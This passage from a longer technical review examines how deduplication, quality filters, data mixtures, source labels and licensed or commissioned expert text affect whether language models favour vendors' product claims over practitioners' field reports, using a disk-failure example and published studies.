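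In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether slightly altered copies of a passage still reinforce one another. They inserted copies of a 100-token passage into a model's training data, then measured how well they could tell that the model had seen it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, ten copies with four tokens changed in each scored 0.87, and a single copy scored 0.59. This suggests that a model can learn from slightly reworded copies almost as if they were exact ones, although the test measured memory for wording, not acceptance of a claim.

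Developers also keep some copies on purpose, because pages that many sites reproduce are often good. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 52.90 with a variable number of copies and 52.14 with exactly one. The training data for the open model *K2-V2* (2025) was deduplicated, and then each remaining web document was repeated 3, 5, 8 or 10 times, depending on how many copies it originally had. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages other than English, repeats a document up to 10 times, based on the size of its cluster of duplicates. The highest weight goes to the cluster size whose documents the quality filters removed least often, and very large clusters get little or no extra weight.

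These choices matter for the disk example, in which each of the 30 vendor texts had 30 copies and the 100 practitioner pages had none.

| Treatment of copies | Weight of vendor texts | Weight of practitioner texts | Probability of the vendor's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all copies | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Keep one copy of each | 30 | 100 | 0.23 |
| K2-V2's weights (5 for this cluster size) | 150 | 100 | 0.60 |
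| FineWeb2's weights, if this cluster size gets the maximum of 10 | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |

Under either weighting scheme, the vendor's figure can become the likeliest answer again after the developer has removed the duplicates.

Stricter cleaning risks removing practitioners' accounts. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a model for manufacturing text, removed about 80% of its documents because they were close to others in wording or meaning. It is unclear how many of those were reseller copies. *CuraWeb* (2026) warns that comparing pages by meaning can delete valuable technical documents, because specialist texts share so much terminology that they look alike. A program that compares pages this way could treat two engineers' accounts of different faults in the same pump as duplicates and keep only one.

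## Whether models learn in training which sources are reliable

In the disk example, a model that can't tell vendor pages from practitioner pages gives the maker's 0.35% failure rate a probability of 0.9. A model that had learned to discount failure rates published by sellers would give it a lower probability. Pretraining contains no explicit rule for doing this, so the model would have to pick it up while learning to predict text.

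### How prediction can favour one source

Suppose two websites, A and B, each publish a failure rate for each of the same 1,000 disks and never agree. Repair logs elsewhere in the training data match site A's figures nine times out of ten. A model that ignores the difference between the sites can only give each figure a probability of 0.5 when predicting a log. Giving A's figure a probability of 0.9 lowers the average training loss, so training can lead the model to rely on A.

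Training favors Site A because its pages help predict other pages, not because they are true. It would favor Site A just as much if the repair logs had copied their figures from that site.

### Two experiments with invented sources

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested the idea with two fictitious news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. They made up 60 chatbots, and the outlets gave conflicting accounts of what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of texts. They then asked it what the other 20 chatbots did, having shown it only the two conflicting accounts of each.

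| Unattributed text that agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The last row indicates how noisy the results are, since neither outlet was more reliable there. The other rows show which outlet the model favoured, but not how strongly, because a system that always gives its most likely answer can turn a slight preference into a nearly perfect score. The model also only had to describe the chatbot in this test. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make it act like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, the results were inconclusive.

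*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a source's record in one body of text changes how a model learns from new text. The researchers replaced most of the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". In the first round of training, they trained the model on questions and answers about these aliases, such as what xyz did (queen), and on definitions of who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did.

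In the second round, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Some definitions carried one tag and some the other, but all were correct, and nothing in the new text rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned later. They describe the difference as "small but significant", and it held up over 20 repeats with Pythia-2.8B, an open model. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

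When the tags were right only 95% of the time, the model adopted wrong definitions with the good tag more readily than correct definitions with the bad tag. A source with a good record can therefore pass on its mistakes too. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, but the models also learned less overall.

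When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third tag it had never seen, ahead of those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained, and the cause of the main effect is also uncertain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence that, for the reliable tag, learning a definition and learning the matching answers push the weights in similar directions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the model inferring a source's reliability from whether other training text supports what the source states.

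Both experiments used older models, GPT-3 from 2020 and Pythia from 2023, and the training texts were short artificial sentences. More recent support comes from *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), which describes small networks trained on tasks whose written descriptions were sometimes irrelevant. The networks relied on the descriptions almost as much as was statistically optimal, in line with how reliable the descriptions had been in training. By the paper's formula, precision adds little to the value of a source that is sometimes irrelevant. Making an always relevant description ten times as precise multiplies its value by about eighteen. If one description in ten is irrelevant, the same improvement raises its value only from 4.1 worked examples to 4.7.

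### What models have learned from the real web

Real web pages aren't tagged for reliability, so researchers have to infer what a model has learned about sources from its answers. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured how often a model's answers match trusted publishers' positions on disputed claims. They collected 20,871 claims from articles by professional fact-checkers, of which 14,225 had a clear verdict of true or false. For each of these, they gave the model the date and country and asked for a one-word answer to a question, such as whether scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid.

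About 88% of the clear verdicts were "false", so a model that always answered "No" would be right about 88% of the time. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims the model accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. Always answering "No" scores 50% on this measure. They tested three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model of the time.

| PaLM-2 size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
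|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 80% |

The rise from near-random to 80% came entirely from accepting more true claims. The smallest model rejected almost everything, and the largest was no better than the middle one at rejecting false claims. The measure also counts agreement regardless of how the model reached it. A model may have read the fact-check itself in training, in which case its agreement would not show how it weighs publishers in general.

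A newer study, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026), directly tests how models use sources. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet had given a different figure, and measured how far their answers moved. They used 132 outlets with published reliability scores. The size of the move had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When two outlets gave the same figure, the models moved further for the more reliable one only 51–52% of the time. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5 (released in 2025), did no better.

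Training had nevertheless given the models a rough idea of the outlets' reputations, though it had little influence on their answers until they were asked for it. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet's reliability first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores. The subsequent moves in their answers correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published scores. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) also reports learned credibility judgements about eight news outlets, in models that take images as well as text, and some of those judgements were poorly calibrated.

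A model can probably learn easily which newspapers are reliable, because people constantly write about that. Far fewer people write about the reliability of pump makers, so a model has less to learn from.

### Training with the source attached

In ordinary pretraining, a model sees a page's text without its address and has to guess the source from the wording. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple formula for this:

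P(next word) = sum over sources of P(next word, given the source) × P(source, given the text so far)

In the disk example, the probability that the source is a vendor starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.26 after the words "in field use". A source label makes this guess unnecessary because it shows whether a vendor wrote the page.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without addresses. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training, which needed 50% more data to reach 56.7. When the researchers kept the addresses to the end, the average fell to 50.3 because the model depended on them. These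 are single runs, since repeating them would have cost too much.

It is less clear whether this model learned which sites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string, the average was again 56.7. The model benefited from information about which pages came from the same site, and the meaning of the names added nothing. It may have learned to give more weight to useful sites, or only to organise the text better, without distinguishing sites by quality. Gao and colleagues consider both explanations and don't choose between them.

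The best evidence for the first explanation comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many facts the models stored. When junk made up seven-eighths of the training text, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk, although each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Putting the same marker in front of every useful biography, with nothing to explain what it meant, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

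However, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, "useful" in that experiment meant that the training data contained many documents about the same person, whether or not those documents were right. By this standard, a datasheet that a hundred resellers have copied would count as useful text, while a technician's only post about a failed bearing would count as junk.

The label also has to be specific. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and labels for topic and format made no difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then showed that quality scores with many levels instead of three speed up training as much as addresses do. Combining the two brought no further gain. The topic and format labels that failed came from WebOrganizer, so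 telling a model that a text is a "Product Page" about "Hardware" may be too vague to help. Both studies measured learning speed, though, and a label too coarse to speed up learning could still help a model discount a claim.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, suggests that models struggle to discard untrustworthy sources partly because they rarely see several documents on one subject together in training. It argues that models trained with source labels might do better, but the only such models at the time were small prototypes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has since described a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training text. Their stated aim was for the model to learn more from the same data, which doesn't require it to judge whether a source is honest.

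### When labels fail

Training on labelled text can also make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar combined five choices, each between two sets of rules, and up to five labels indicated which choices applied. Half the training strings had no labels. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled strings and counted how often the models completed them grammatically.

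| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models trained with three or five labels couldn't work out which rules applied from only five symbols, but with 25 they did at least as well as the model trained without labels. A question such as "How reliable is the Exos X24?" may likewise be too short to show whether the user wants the rating or the field rate. Gao and colleagues ran most of their tests with five worked examples in the prompt, and Higuchi's results suggest that labels should help in that case.

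None of these experiments tests whether labels help a model choose between competing answers. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closest in *MAPLE*. They wrote questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Two different answers can both be true, each for its own country, much as a rated failure rate and a field rate can both be true. They trained some models on news articles labelled with the web address, country and continent, and others on the same articles without labels. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country each time, and counted how often the model shifted towards the right answer for both.

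Training with labels raised this rate from 6.04% to 7.78% for models with one billion parameters, and from 21.36% to 24.13% for models with three billion. The larger model without labels did far better than the smaller one with them. The prompt also had to include the country. For disks, this suggests that users of a model trained on labelled text would still need to specify in the prompt that they want operators' figures.

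Labels could instead let users judge the source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained an existing model on 100,000 artificial documents, each with its own identifier, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the document that supplied the answer. The model could do this reasonably well even for documents that the fine-tuning questions hadn't covered, with little harm to its ability to predict text. The training had to repeat each document several times with the sentences in different orders, and placing the identifier only at the end of a document didn't work. Each fact appeared in just one document, whereas a product claim copied by a hundred resellers would give the model a hundred possible citations, most of them to a shop instead of the manufacturer.

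### Whether this carries over to vendors

None of these experiments used product claims, and there is reason to expect a weaker or even opposite effect for vendors. Take the 1,000 pages about one disk again. The figure on a vendor page matches 899 of the other 999 pages (90%), while the figure on a practitioner page matches only 99 (10%). In training, a model learns to treat a source as reliable when it helps predict other text, so on these pages it would learn that the practitioners are the unreliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can likewise seem reliable because so much text repeats them.

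If operators' posts about other faults usually agree with later incident reports, a model might learn to give somewhat more weight to the failure rates those operators report. But it can learn to discount vendors' claims only where its training data contradicts them, and much of the contradicting evidence is never published. For most pumps, the training data would include the rated output many times but rarely a measurement from a working plant.

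The other difficulty is that a seller's reliability depends on the type of claim. Suppose a disk maker's site makes 100 claims. It is right about all 95 that concern dimensions, voltages and connectors, but only one of the five that compare the product with its rivals. The site as a whole is right 96% of the time, but a model that applied this score to the comparisons would trust them far too much, since only 20% of them are true. A low score for the whole site would make the model doubt the supply voltage. Ashkinaze and colleagues limited their study to news outlets partly for this reason. They note that Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about films, and that no one has large-scale data on reliability by both source and claim.

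A site's address can't distinguish these cases. Seagate's site contains both the advertisement for 2.5 million hours and the support page that explains why field figures are lower. Gao and colleagues tried the full address of each page, which worked about as well as the site's address alone, averaging 56.8. A full address could distinguish an advertisement from a support page, but not two claims in the same datasheet.

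*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) offers a way to test how far trust in a source carries over from one type of claim to another. It gives fictional informants a track record of accuracy, then has them explain an event in natural or spiritual terms. The wording of each explanation is the same regardless of who gives it. A similar test for vendors could train a model on a fictitious disk maker whose stated dimensions are always accurate but whose comparisons are often wrong, then check whether the model accepts the maker's next comparison as readily as its next stated dimension.

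## Data filters, mixtures and added expert text

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, choose how much of each kind to keep, and sometimes pay for text that crawlers can't reach. So even if vendor pages outnumber practitioner pages nine to one on the web, the ratio in the training data may be different.

### Two quality filters

A quality filter is a program that scores web pages and decides which enter the training data. One of the best known produced Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu dataset. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how researchers asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, ran it over 15 trillion tokens, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which totaled 1.3 trillion tokens.

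The rating prompt concerns teaching at primary and grade-school level, which the researchers chose to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A page can earn its first point even if it includes "advertisements and promotional material", and it earns later points for clear, coherent, textbook-like writing. No points depend on who wrote the page or whether its claims are true.

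The filter works well by the usual measures. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the filtered text instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

DCLM-fasttext, the filter presented in *DataComp-LM* (2024), selects web pages that resemble a reference set. Part of that set is OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, mostly from conversations with GPT-4. The rest comes from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), this part includes only the highest-voted answers. A simple classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words to learn to distinguish the reference texts from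 random web pages. Developers then keep the pages it scores highest.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would assign:

score = p(page in reference set) / [p(page in reference set) + p(page on the ordinary web)]

A page scores 0.8 if it is four times as typical of the reference set as of the web, and 0.2 if it is a quarter as typical. Being unlike ordinary web text can therefore raise a page's score. Product pages are common on the web and presumably rare in GPT-4 conversations, so this kind of filter should remove many of them.

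### Choosing a mixture with RegMix

Developers can also set the data mixture, the proportions in which they use different kinds of text. *RegMix* (2024) describes a way to find good proportions without training many large models. The developer trains many small models, each on a different random mixture, and fits a regression that predicts a model's error on a chosen target from its mixture. The developer then uses the regression to score a huge number of other mixtures, which takes little compute, and trains the large model on the one with the lowest predicted error.

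Wettig and colleagues applied this method to WebOrganizer's topics and formats. For each set of categories, they trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens. Their targets were MMLU and HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking how an everyday situation continues. To check the regression, they compared its predicted ranking of 50 held-out mixtures with the actual ranking and found a correlation of about 0.9.

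They then trained models with a billion parameters and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. The unfiltered corpus gave 51.6%, the RegMix mixture 54.6% and FineWeb-Edu's filter 54.2%. Using both the mixture and the filter gave 56.2%.

### How filtering changes the balance

Wettig and colleagues also published the share of each format that remained after filtering. Each filter kept the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens from a corpus of 200 billion, or about 15% of the text. The last column shows the mixture that RegMix predicted for the two benchmarks together.

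| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Promotional total | 18.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
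| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| First-hand total | 11.0% | 5.8% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Promotional ÷ first-hand | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

FineWeb-Edu's filter more than halved the share of promotional text, but it cut first-hand accounts almost as much, so the ratio of promotional to first-hand text fell only from 1.7 to 1.5. DCLM-fasttext reduced the ratio to 0.3, mainly by keeping forum text, which is unsurprising because part of its reference set came from a forum.

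The totals are only a rough guide, and Wettig and colleagues did not group the formats this way. Many people in comment sections have no practical knowledge of the subject. DCLM-fasttext also keeps more text about games and entertainment than the other methods, so many of the extra comments may be about films. Adding tutorials, academic writing and documentation to the first-hand total lowers FineWeb-Edu's ratio from 1.05 to 0.36, because the filter strongly favours tutorials and academic papers.

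The effect on one product claim depends on where practitioners write. In the disk example, 900 pages give the maker's failure rate of 0.35% and 100 give the operators' 3.30%. Suppose that the 900 are product pages and that each filter treats disk pages like other pages of the same format. A model that matches frequencies would then give the maker's figure these probabilities:

| The 100 practitioner pages are | No filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
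|---|---|---|---|
| User reviews | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Comment sections | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

If operators write only reviews, FineWeb-Edu's filter increases the vendor's majority. Only one combination, question-and-answer threads filtered by DCLM-fasttext, makes the operators' figure the more likely answer.

The filters also change each subject's share of the training text. Industrial topics rise from 1.7% of the corpus to 2.4% with FineWeb-Edu but fall to 0.8% with DCLM-fasttext. Hardware falls from 2.1% to 1.0% with FineWeb-Edu and to 1.7% with DCLM-fasttext. Training on DCLM-fasttext's selection may therefore give a model a better balance of sources overall but much less text about pumps.

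### The tests behind the filters

Developers judge filters and mixtures by benchmark scores, and the usual benchmarks don't test field knowledge. MMLU and HellaSwag have no questions about how a disk performs after three years in a hot machine room. RegMix cut user reviews to 0.0% of the mixture, presumably because reviews don't help with exam questions or everyday common sense.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the effect. When Wettig and colleagues optimised the mixture for MMLU alone, the ratio of promotional to first-hand text was 0.8. For HellaSwag alone it was 1.9, higher than in the unfiltered corpus.

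Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar dependence with filters. They built several, each with a different reference set, and tested the resulting models on the easier ARC questions. The filter that used ARC's own questions as its reference set produced the best results.

A developer who wanted field knowledge could therefore choose a different target. RegMix's example uses text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and a few thousand questions answered from maintenance records could serve the same purpose. However, the records would have to cover many products. When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered very strictly using a reference set of mathematical web pages, scores dropped, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

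Some evidence indicates that training on first-hand opinions helps models even on standard benchmarks. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compares small models trained on different kinds of web text. Opinion text, which includes reviews and opinion blogs, was among the most helpful, while news gave poor results. This suggests that filters which remove nearly all reviews may be discarding useful text.

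### Style and topic instead of independence

Many developers apply simple formatting rules before any classifier, and these can remove a technician's notes. FineWeb drops a document if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. A repair log with separate lines reading "Pump 3 down again", "seal leaking", "new seal 14 June" and "leaking by 2 July" would fail both rules. Many datasheets would fail them too, but a vendor's white paper passes easily because it is written in full paragraphs.

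Style also affects the classifiers' scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages to read like Wikipedia articles while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6–7% of the pages passed the filter only after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that some of the rewrites may have changed more than the style, so the figures are approximate.

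They also had three people rate each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. This gap suggests that language models score polished text too highly, though it is probably smaller on ordinary pages, because the sample consisted of pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

A company can pay someone to write in an encyclopedic style, while an engineer posting a repair note has little reason to write that way. None of these experiments scored white papers separately, but based on their results, a white paper would probably pass a filter that rejects a terse repair note.

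Models trained on the filtered data show the same preference. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| General web text (C4) | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Wikipedia articles on engineering | 14.9 | 13.9 |
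| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |

The filter made the model better at predicting formal writing about engineering but worse at predicting how people talk on forums. The model may have learned more about how a pump works in principle and less about the problems owners report.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether such filters actually measure quality. If the filters did, a model trained on high-scoring text should sometimes predict low-scoring text better than a model trained on the low-scoring text itself, because clean examples are easier to learn from. The researchers saw this effect when they deliberately corrupted documents, but not with pages sorted by a classifier. They concluded that classifier scores are closer to a measure of style or subject.

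Some newer filters judge pages in groups. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) sorts pages into clusters by meaning and has a language model rate a sample from each. The method keeps a cluster if nearly all the sampled pages are good, discards it if nearly all are bad, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process. This saves a great deal of computing. With a 5% tolerance, though, the method would probably discard all 100 pages in a cluster of 97 bad forum posts and three careful accounts of a bearing failure. The experiments used FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt, so they also applied its standard of quality.

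### Filters for promotional text

Some recent methods target advertising directly. *UltraX* (2026) presents a model that edits web pages before training. It deletes advertisements, navigation menus and contact details, and discards pages that contain only advertising. It must leave clean text unchanged, so it can remove a banner from a pump maker's article but would probably keep the article's claims.

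The commercial bias rating from Idahl and colleagues comes closer to the problem because it distinguishes a company blog with useful information ("moderate") from a marketing article disguised as information ("heavy"). They found heavily promotional pages even in the "high" tier of Nemotron-CC, a large dataset that Nvidia sorted by quality. A developer could combine this rating with others, for example to keep pages that contain careful reasoning and little promotion. Their reasoning rating places a troubleshooting log with a clear chain of cause and effect at the highest level, "analytical". But Idahl and colleagues had not yet tested whether training on text selected this way improves a model.

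Advertisements written to look like customer posts are harder to catch. *CHASM* (2026) examines covert advertisements on Chinese social media that are disguised as posts about everyday life. These advertisements often focus on a single product, while genuine posts tend to mention several brands. Sellers sometimes put the purchase link in a picture or a comment, or send readers to a private chat. A training set that keeps only the text of the post would lose those clues. A filter that favours forum posts would also favour advertisements that read like them.

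Removing duplicates can increase the share of advertising. The FineWeb team first tried removing every page that also appeared in a more recent crawl. In a crawl from 2013, this deleted about 90% of the text, and the remaining 10% contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the deleted part. The team then removed duplicates within each crawl separately instead.

Reducing the amount of text about one seller may not reduce a model's preference for it either. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 700,000 examples to judge whether an advertisement suits a search. When the researchers changed only the retailer's name in each case, one retailer ranked second. Removing a random half of that retailer's training examples left its rank unchanged, but removing half of its favourable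 examples lowered it. Because the retailer's score barely moved in the latter case, from 59.6% to 59.7%, other retailers' scores must have risen.

That model learned from labelled examples, so the result may not apply to pretraining. If it does, a developer who randomly removes half of a vendor's pages will achieve little, because the remaining pages will still contain the same proportion of praise.

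### What recent open models do

Open models from 2025 and 2026 still rely on these methods. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its training data. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a new classifier trained on a broader reference set, which included OpenHermes, Explain Like I'm Five, real teaching materials and model-written textbook-style text. No category was added for field reports or maintenance records.

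*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more flexible system. Its developers sorted web text by WebOrganizer topic and quality, then chose how much to take from each topic. Within a topic, they repeated the best pages more often, which gave better results than just discarding low-scoring pages. However, they did not also sort pages by format, so a disk maker's product page and an operator's post about the same disk fall under the same topic, and only the quality score affects how often each is repeated.

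Developers may also filter less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, a model trained on the unfiltered pool outperformed models trained on any of the filtered versions, including DCLM-Baseline, which kept only 2.1% of the pool. If large developers do filter less, more repair notes and more product pages will reach the training data, and the ratio between them will move back towards that of the raw web.

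### Buying access to forums

Filters can only select from data a developer already has. Developers can get more practitioner knowledge by licensing it, commissioning it or using private records.

Forum licences are the simplest option because the text already exists. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, Reddit valued its data licences at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. Stack Overflow signed agreements with Google and OpenAI the same year. Some of its users deleted or defaced their answers in protest, and the site suspended several of them. The people who wrote the posts generally receive none of the licence money, so the deals give them little reason to write more.

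In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 well-written examples, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. But Zhou and colleagues argue that the examples mainly taught the model how to answer, and that nearly all its knowledge came from pretraining. Fine-tuning on a thousand forum answers may therefore make a model write more like an engineer without adding much practical knowledge, such as which pumps fail.

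A licence also doesn't guarantee that the text is independent of vendors. It covers any covert advertisements and copied failure rates in the text, so a developer still has to sort the text after paying for it.

### Hiring specialists

AI companies also pay specialists to write example answers or rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. For a question about disk reliability, a storage engineer might write a rubric that adds points for asking about temperature and age and deducts points for presenting the manufacturer's rating as a forecast. A program can then use the rubric to score many answers during training.

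*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with rubrics raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by roughly 30% relative to training on a single overall rating of each answer. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, guided by reference answers, so the result supports using detailed criteria more than it supports hiring experts to write them.

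OpenAI reports that 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). When OpenAI also asked physicians to improve its models' answers, they could improve those from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models. Specialists may therefore add more by grading answers, or by supplying unpublished facts, than by rewriting answers that a model already writes well.

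Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model learned unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as it learned them, made more mistakes about things it had known before. So practitioner knowledge missing from pretraining may be hard to add safely with a few expert answers.

Cost also limits coverage. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, said they earned an average of more than $85 an hour in 2025. If a carefully checked answer takes two hours, 10,000 answers would cost more than $1.7 million in wages alone. That would cover a catalogue of 5,000 pumps with only two answers per pump.

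Developers also tend to commission work that can be done at a desk. For GDPval, a test published in 2025, OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks from 44 occupations. The test left out manual work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge. Although GDPval is used to test models rather than train them, anyone commissioning written training examples also has difficulty capturing these kinds of work.

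Experts also disagree. When two of GDPval's specialists compared the same pieces of work, they agreed 71% of the time. If developers average experts' judgements, they can lose a minority view based on unusual operating conditions, even if it is correct for those conditions.

Specialists may have commercial ties too. Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that 57% of eligible US physicians had received at least one payment from a drug or device company between 2013 and 2022. Most received very little, often as a meal, and a payment doesn't prove that someone's advice is biased. Few other trades have a public register of such payments, so a developer that hires pump or database consultants may have to rely on what they choose to disclose.

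### Maintenance and incident records

Private records come closest to what operators know, because technicians write them as part of their work and usually have no product to sell. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) is one of the clearest tests. Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia continued training Llama 2 models on about 24 billion tokens, mostly from the company's own design code, documentation and bug reports. The largest model did better than GPT-4 at answering Nvidia engineers' questions and writing scripts for chip-design tools, and about as well at summarising bugs. The extra pretraining took less than 1.5% of the computing power needed to train such a model from scratch.

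Both models are old. The gain came from documents and code as well as bug reports, so it isn't clear how much the bug reports contributed. The records also came from only one company. A water utility that trained a model on its own repair history would learn a lot about its own pumps, but perhaps little that applies to a plant with cleaner water or a different maintenance schedule. Utilities could pool their records, but supply contracts, customer privacy and fear of lawsuits discourage it.

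*MaintNet* (Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri, 2020), a collection of maintenance logs from aviation, vehicles and buildings, includes tools for handling technicians' abbreviations and misspellings. An ordinary quality filter would probably reject many of these log entries, so a developer would have to exempt or rewrite them. Rewriting could remove details that make an entry useful, such as a part number or an operating temperature.

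NASA addresses the fear of reporting problems in aviation by keeping reports confidential. It has collected incident reports from pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers since 1976, and it removes identifying details before publishing them. The reports are voluntary, so they show how things go wrong but not how often. Public incident records in other fields can be less independent of vendors. Manufacturers submit most of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems, so a developer who added it as practitioner knowledge would also add a lot of vendor text.

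## How models judge conflicting documents in the prompt

A web search can give a model a field figure it never learned in training. If the prompt contains both Seagate's 0.35% and Backblaze's 3.30%, the name attached to each document is one of the few clues about which to follow.

### Which kinds of source models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much such names matter in 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings, products and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in a single detail, such as where an organisation has its headquarters. Both versions were equally plausible, and the models couldn't have seen either in training. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

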